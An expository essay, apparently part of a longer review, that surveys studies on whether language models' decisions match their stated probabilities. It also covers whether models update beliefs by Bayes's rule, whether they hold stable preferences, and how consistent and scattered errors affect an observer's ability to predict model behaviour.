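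A model's stated probabilities can also conflict with one another. Suppose a model's answers put the share of smokers in a group at 30%, and the risk of heart disease at 40% for smokers and 10% for everyone else. Its answer for the whole group's risk should then be 19%. Yamin and colleagues found that the models' answers were often far from the figure implied by their other answers, even for models whose decisions fitted their stated probabilities fairly well. An observer should therefore ask for the probability she needs instead of calculating it from the model's other answers.

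### Betting against a stated belief

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found much larger gaps between confidence and action. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, how likely various future events were. They then gave each model an imaginary $100 to bet on the same events at prediction-market odds. Each model chose the side its stated confidence favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models chose the other side more than half the time.

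Each model bet twice, once to maximise its expected money and once with a goal that made it more cautious. The directions of the two sets of bets correlated at about 0.9. An observer could have predicted a model's bet better from its other bet than from its stated beliefs.

The odds may explain part of the gap, because they are evidence about the event. A model that gave an event a 70% chance might reasonably lower its estimate on seeing that the market gave it 40%. If its new estimate were still above 40%, it should still bet on the event, but with a smaller expected gain. If it lowered its estimate to 40%, it would have no reason to prefer either side.

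Some models may also have misunderstood what the bet required. A model that gives an event a 70% chance when the market price implies 80% should bet against it, because the price is too high. A model that took the instruction to bet in line with its beliefs to mean backing any event it considered likely would bet for it, and would count as inconsistent. Nearly all the models passed an earlier test with a fair coin, but that doesn't rule out this mistake, since neither side of a fair coin is more likely.

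Pal and colleagues also ran two experiments without odds. In one, the models could answer a trivia question directly or look it up with a search tool, which they were told to use only when unsure. In the other, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. Models should search more often and change their answers more readily when their confidence is low. They generally did, but the relationship was only moderate, and for a few combinations of model and measure in the search test it was close to zero.

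Other studies also disagree about whether models' decisions fit their confidence estimates. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that models' decisions about accepting contracts were approximately rational, given the chances of success the models stated. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models with useful confidence estimates mostly kept answering even when a wrong answer carried a heavy penalty.

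Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models answer a question, report their confidence and then decide whether to give the answer to a user or withhold it. The reported confidence was more closely related to this decision than to whether the answer was right. Reported confidence may therefore be a good way to predict what a model will do, even though it is a poor guide to whether the model's answer is right.

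### How far models and tasks explain the disagreement

Model capability explains some of the difference between the two studies' results. Smolin and Wilder put the same questions to nine models and found that the weaker ones were less coherent, and most of the models that Pal and colleagues tested were older or smaller than the strongest of those nine. But Pal and colleagues also found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much weaker models.

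Small models can still fail at simple decisions. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 2 to 12 billion weights. They first asked for a probability from the evidence alone, then added the payoffs and asked for both a probability and a decision. In one example, the model must decide whether to offer support to a student who has failed every course. The penalty is 100 for unnecessary support and 1,000 for failing to support a student who then drops out, so the model should offer support if the chance of dropping out is above 9.1%.

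These stakes are not evidence about whether the student will drop out, so they shouldn't affect the probability. The small models often changed it anyway, and they also chose actions that didn't fit the probability they had just stated. When stakes alter a model's beliefs, an observer can't use a belief she learned from one question to predict the answer to another.

Yamin and colleagues then trained the models to keep their original probability and take the action that followed from it. The models' decisions became much more coherent, often even in domains and wordings left out of the training. A model's coherence therefore depends on its training as well as its size, so two models of the same size may not be equally predictable.

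How well attributed beliefs predict a single model's behavior also varies by task. GPT-4o usually bet against its stated confidence, but it and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent models when users challenged their answers. Adding DeepSeek R1's action reduced the error in predicting illness by 22% in the heart disease task, but gave no improvement in a task about crying babies.

The studies also used different standards. Smolin and Wilder's main test allowed each question its own threshold, so a model that always waited for 40% confidence when it should have acted at 20% could still get a high score. Pal and colleagues compared each bet with the best one for the stated confidence, so the same behavior would count as an error. Because the models, tasks and standards all differed, nobody can say exactly how much each difference contributes. Giving GPT-5.6 Terra the market bets and GPT-4o the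 16 questions would help separate their effects.

### Beliefs after new evidence

Smolin and Wilder kept the evidence in each case fixed, but in a long conversation an observer also has to predict how a model's belief will change. Suppose a model playing Werewolf thinks there is a 30% chance that Jamie is a werewolf, and then sees a clue that it considers twice as likely if she is one than if she isn't. By Bayes's rule, the odds should go from 3:7 to 6:7, which is a probability of about 46%.

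In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) measured how far models' updates depart from Bayes' rule. They tried several ways of having a model take in evidence. Some gave nearly Bayesian results, while with others the model seemed to follow a rule of thumb it had learned. These rules of thumb often did better on the task than an exact Bayesian calculation, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the models' probabilities misdescribe the world.

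For example, suppose the clue about Jamie is four times as likely if she is a werewolf. If a model estimated that it was only twice as likely but raised its belief to 63%, that belief would be correct but inconsistent with its own estimate. An observer who applied Bayes's rule to that estimate would incorrectly predict a belief of 46%.

These findings are compatible with Smolin and Wilder's, because a model can act consistently on its belief at each moment without updating that belief by Bayes's rule. But they limit how far ahead an observer can predict from one measured belief. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models answering without written reasoning updated poorly in a game of twenty questions, and that all of them improved substantially when they could reason first. It also found that reasoning models' probabilities mostly obeyed the basic rules of probability within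 one conversation, but less so across separate ones.

Departures from Bayes's rule do little harm to prediction if they are regular. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that models came close to the rule by default but departed from it in predictable ways. If a model always overreacts to accusations, an observer can allow for that. The results in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) are more worrying for long tasks. Models that began with approximately Bayesian updates moved further from Bayes's rule as a game went on, which the researchers say may make the models harder for people to predict.

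### Do models have stable preferences?

The plain decisions in Smolin and Wilder's experiment came with no payoffs, so an observer can use them to infer something about a model's desires. If a model starts to recommend screening when *z* reaches 10%, it acts as though missing a sick patient were nine times as bad as screening a healthy one. That ratio helps the observer predict the model's decisions about other patients, but it is unlikely to help her predict the model's votes in Werewolf.

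*Utility Engineering* (2025) recorded models' choices in a wide range of scenarios and tested whether a single utility function fitted these stated preferences. It reports that the fit improved as models became more capable, and describes the results as evidence of emerging value systems.

A utility function lets an observer use a model's known choices to predict others. If a model prefers outcome A to B and B to C, the function must give A the highest number, so the observer can predict that the model will choose A over C. One such success means little, because a model that chose at random between each pair would still rank three outcomes consistently three times out of four. But 50 outcomes form 1,225 pairs, and fewer than 240 well-chosen comparisons are enough to rank them all. If the model's choices are consistent, the observer can then predict nearly a thousand others.

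The researchers also examined whether the functions were consistent with expected utility theory. If A has a utility of 10, B has 4 and getting nothing has 0, an even chance of A or nothing has an expected utility of 5. The model should therefore prefer that gamble to a guarantee of B, and an observer could predict this without having seen the model make choices involving gambles.

Consistent answers about imaginary outcomes are not enough to show that a model will act on them. In the betting experiments, models often acted against their earlier answers. A model that always picked the first option would also seem to have preferences if an observer never changed the order. The observer should swap the options, reword the question and then give the model a task in which the preference ought to affect its work. The coin-toss experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closer to such a test, because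 the researchers used the model's favourite tasks to predict text that it wrote outside its own replies.

Goals that a model hasn't written down may not last through even one conversation. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, researchers asked models to choose a secret target and answer a player's yes-or-no questions about it. The target implied by the models' answers shifted from one turn to the next, probably because the choice appeared nowhere in the conversation, so nothing kept later answers consistent with it. An observer who inferred from five answers that the model was "thinking of a tiger" could be wrong about the sixth. She would have more reason to trust her inference if the software had saved the word "tiger" in the context window.

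### Consistent and scattered errors

Suppose two models each fail 30 out of 100 tasks. The first fails the same 30 every time, while the second has a 30% chance of failing any given task. After watching several runs, an observer can predict exactly which tasks the first model will fail. For the second, her best option is to predict success every time, and she will be wrong on about 30% of the tasks.

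The usual way to separate the two kinds of error is to ask a model the same question many times:

average squared error = (average answer − correct answer)² + variance of the answers

The variance of a model's answers is their average squared distance from their own average. If the correct probability is 20%, a model that always gives 30% has a squared error of 100. A model whose answers average 20% but typically miss it by 10 points also has an average squared error of 100. The two models are equally accurate, but an observer can predict only the first model's next answer.

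If a model deletes a file in one run out of 50, a hidden wish to delete it would be a poor explanation unless something distinguished that run from the others. Repeating the run is an easy way to check. Reading the model's reasoning may also help, as it did in Smolin and Wilder's experiment.

Scattered errors add up over long tasks. If a model has a 1% chance at each step of doing something an observer couldn't foresee, it will get through 100 steps as predicted about 37% of the time, and through 500 steps less than 1% of the time. The observer may still predict the result if the model notices its mistakes and returns to its goal, just as a club player can predict that a strong chess program will win without knowing its moves. If a mistake changes what the model is trying to do, she can't predict the result either. She can then only run the model many times and estimate how often it will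 finish the task.
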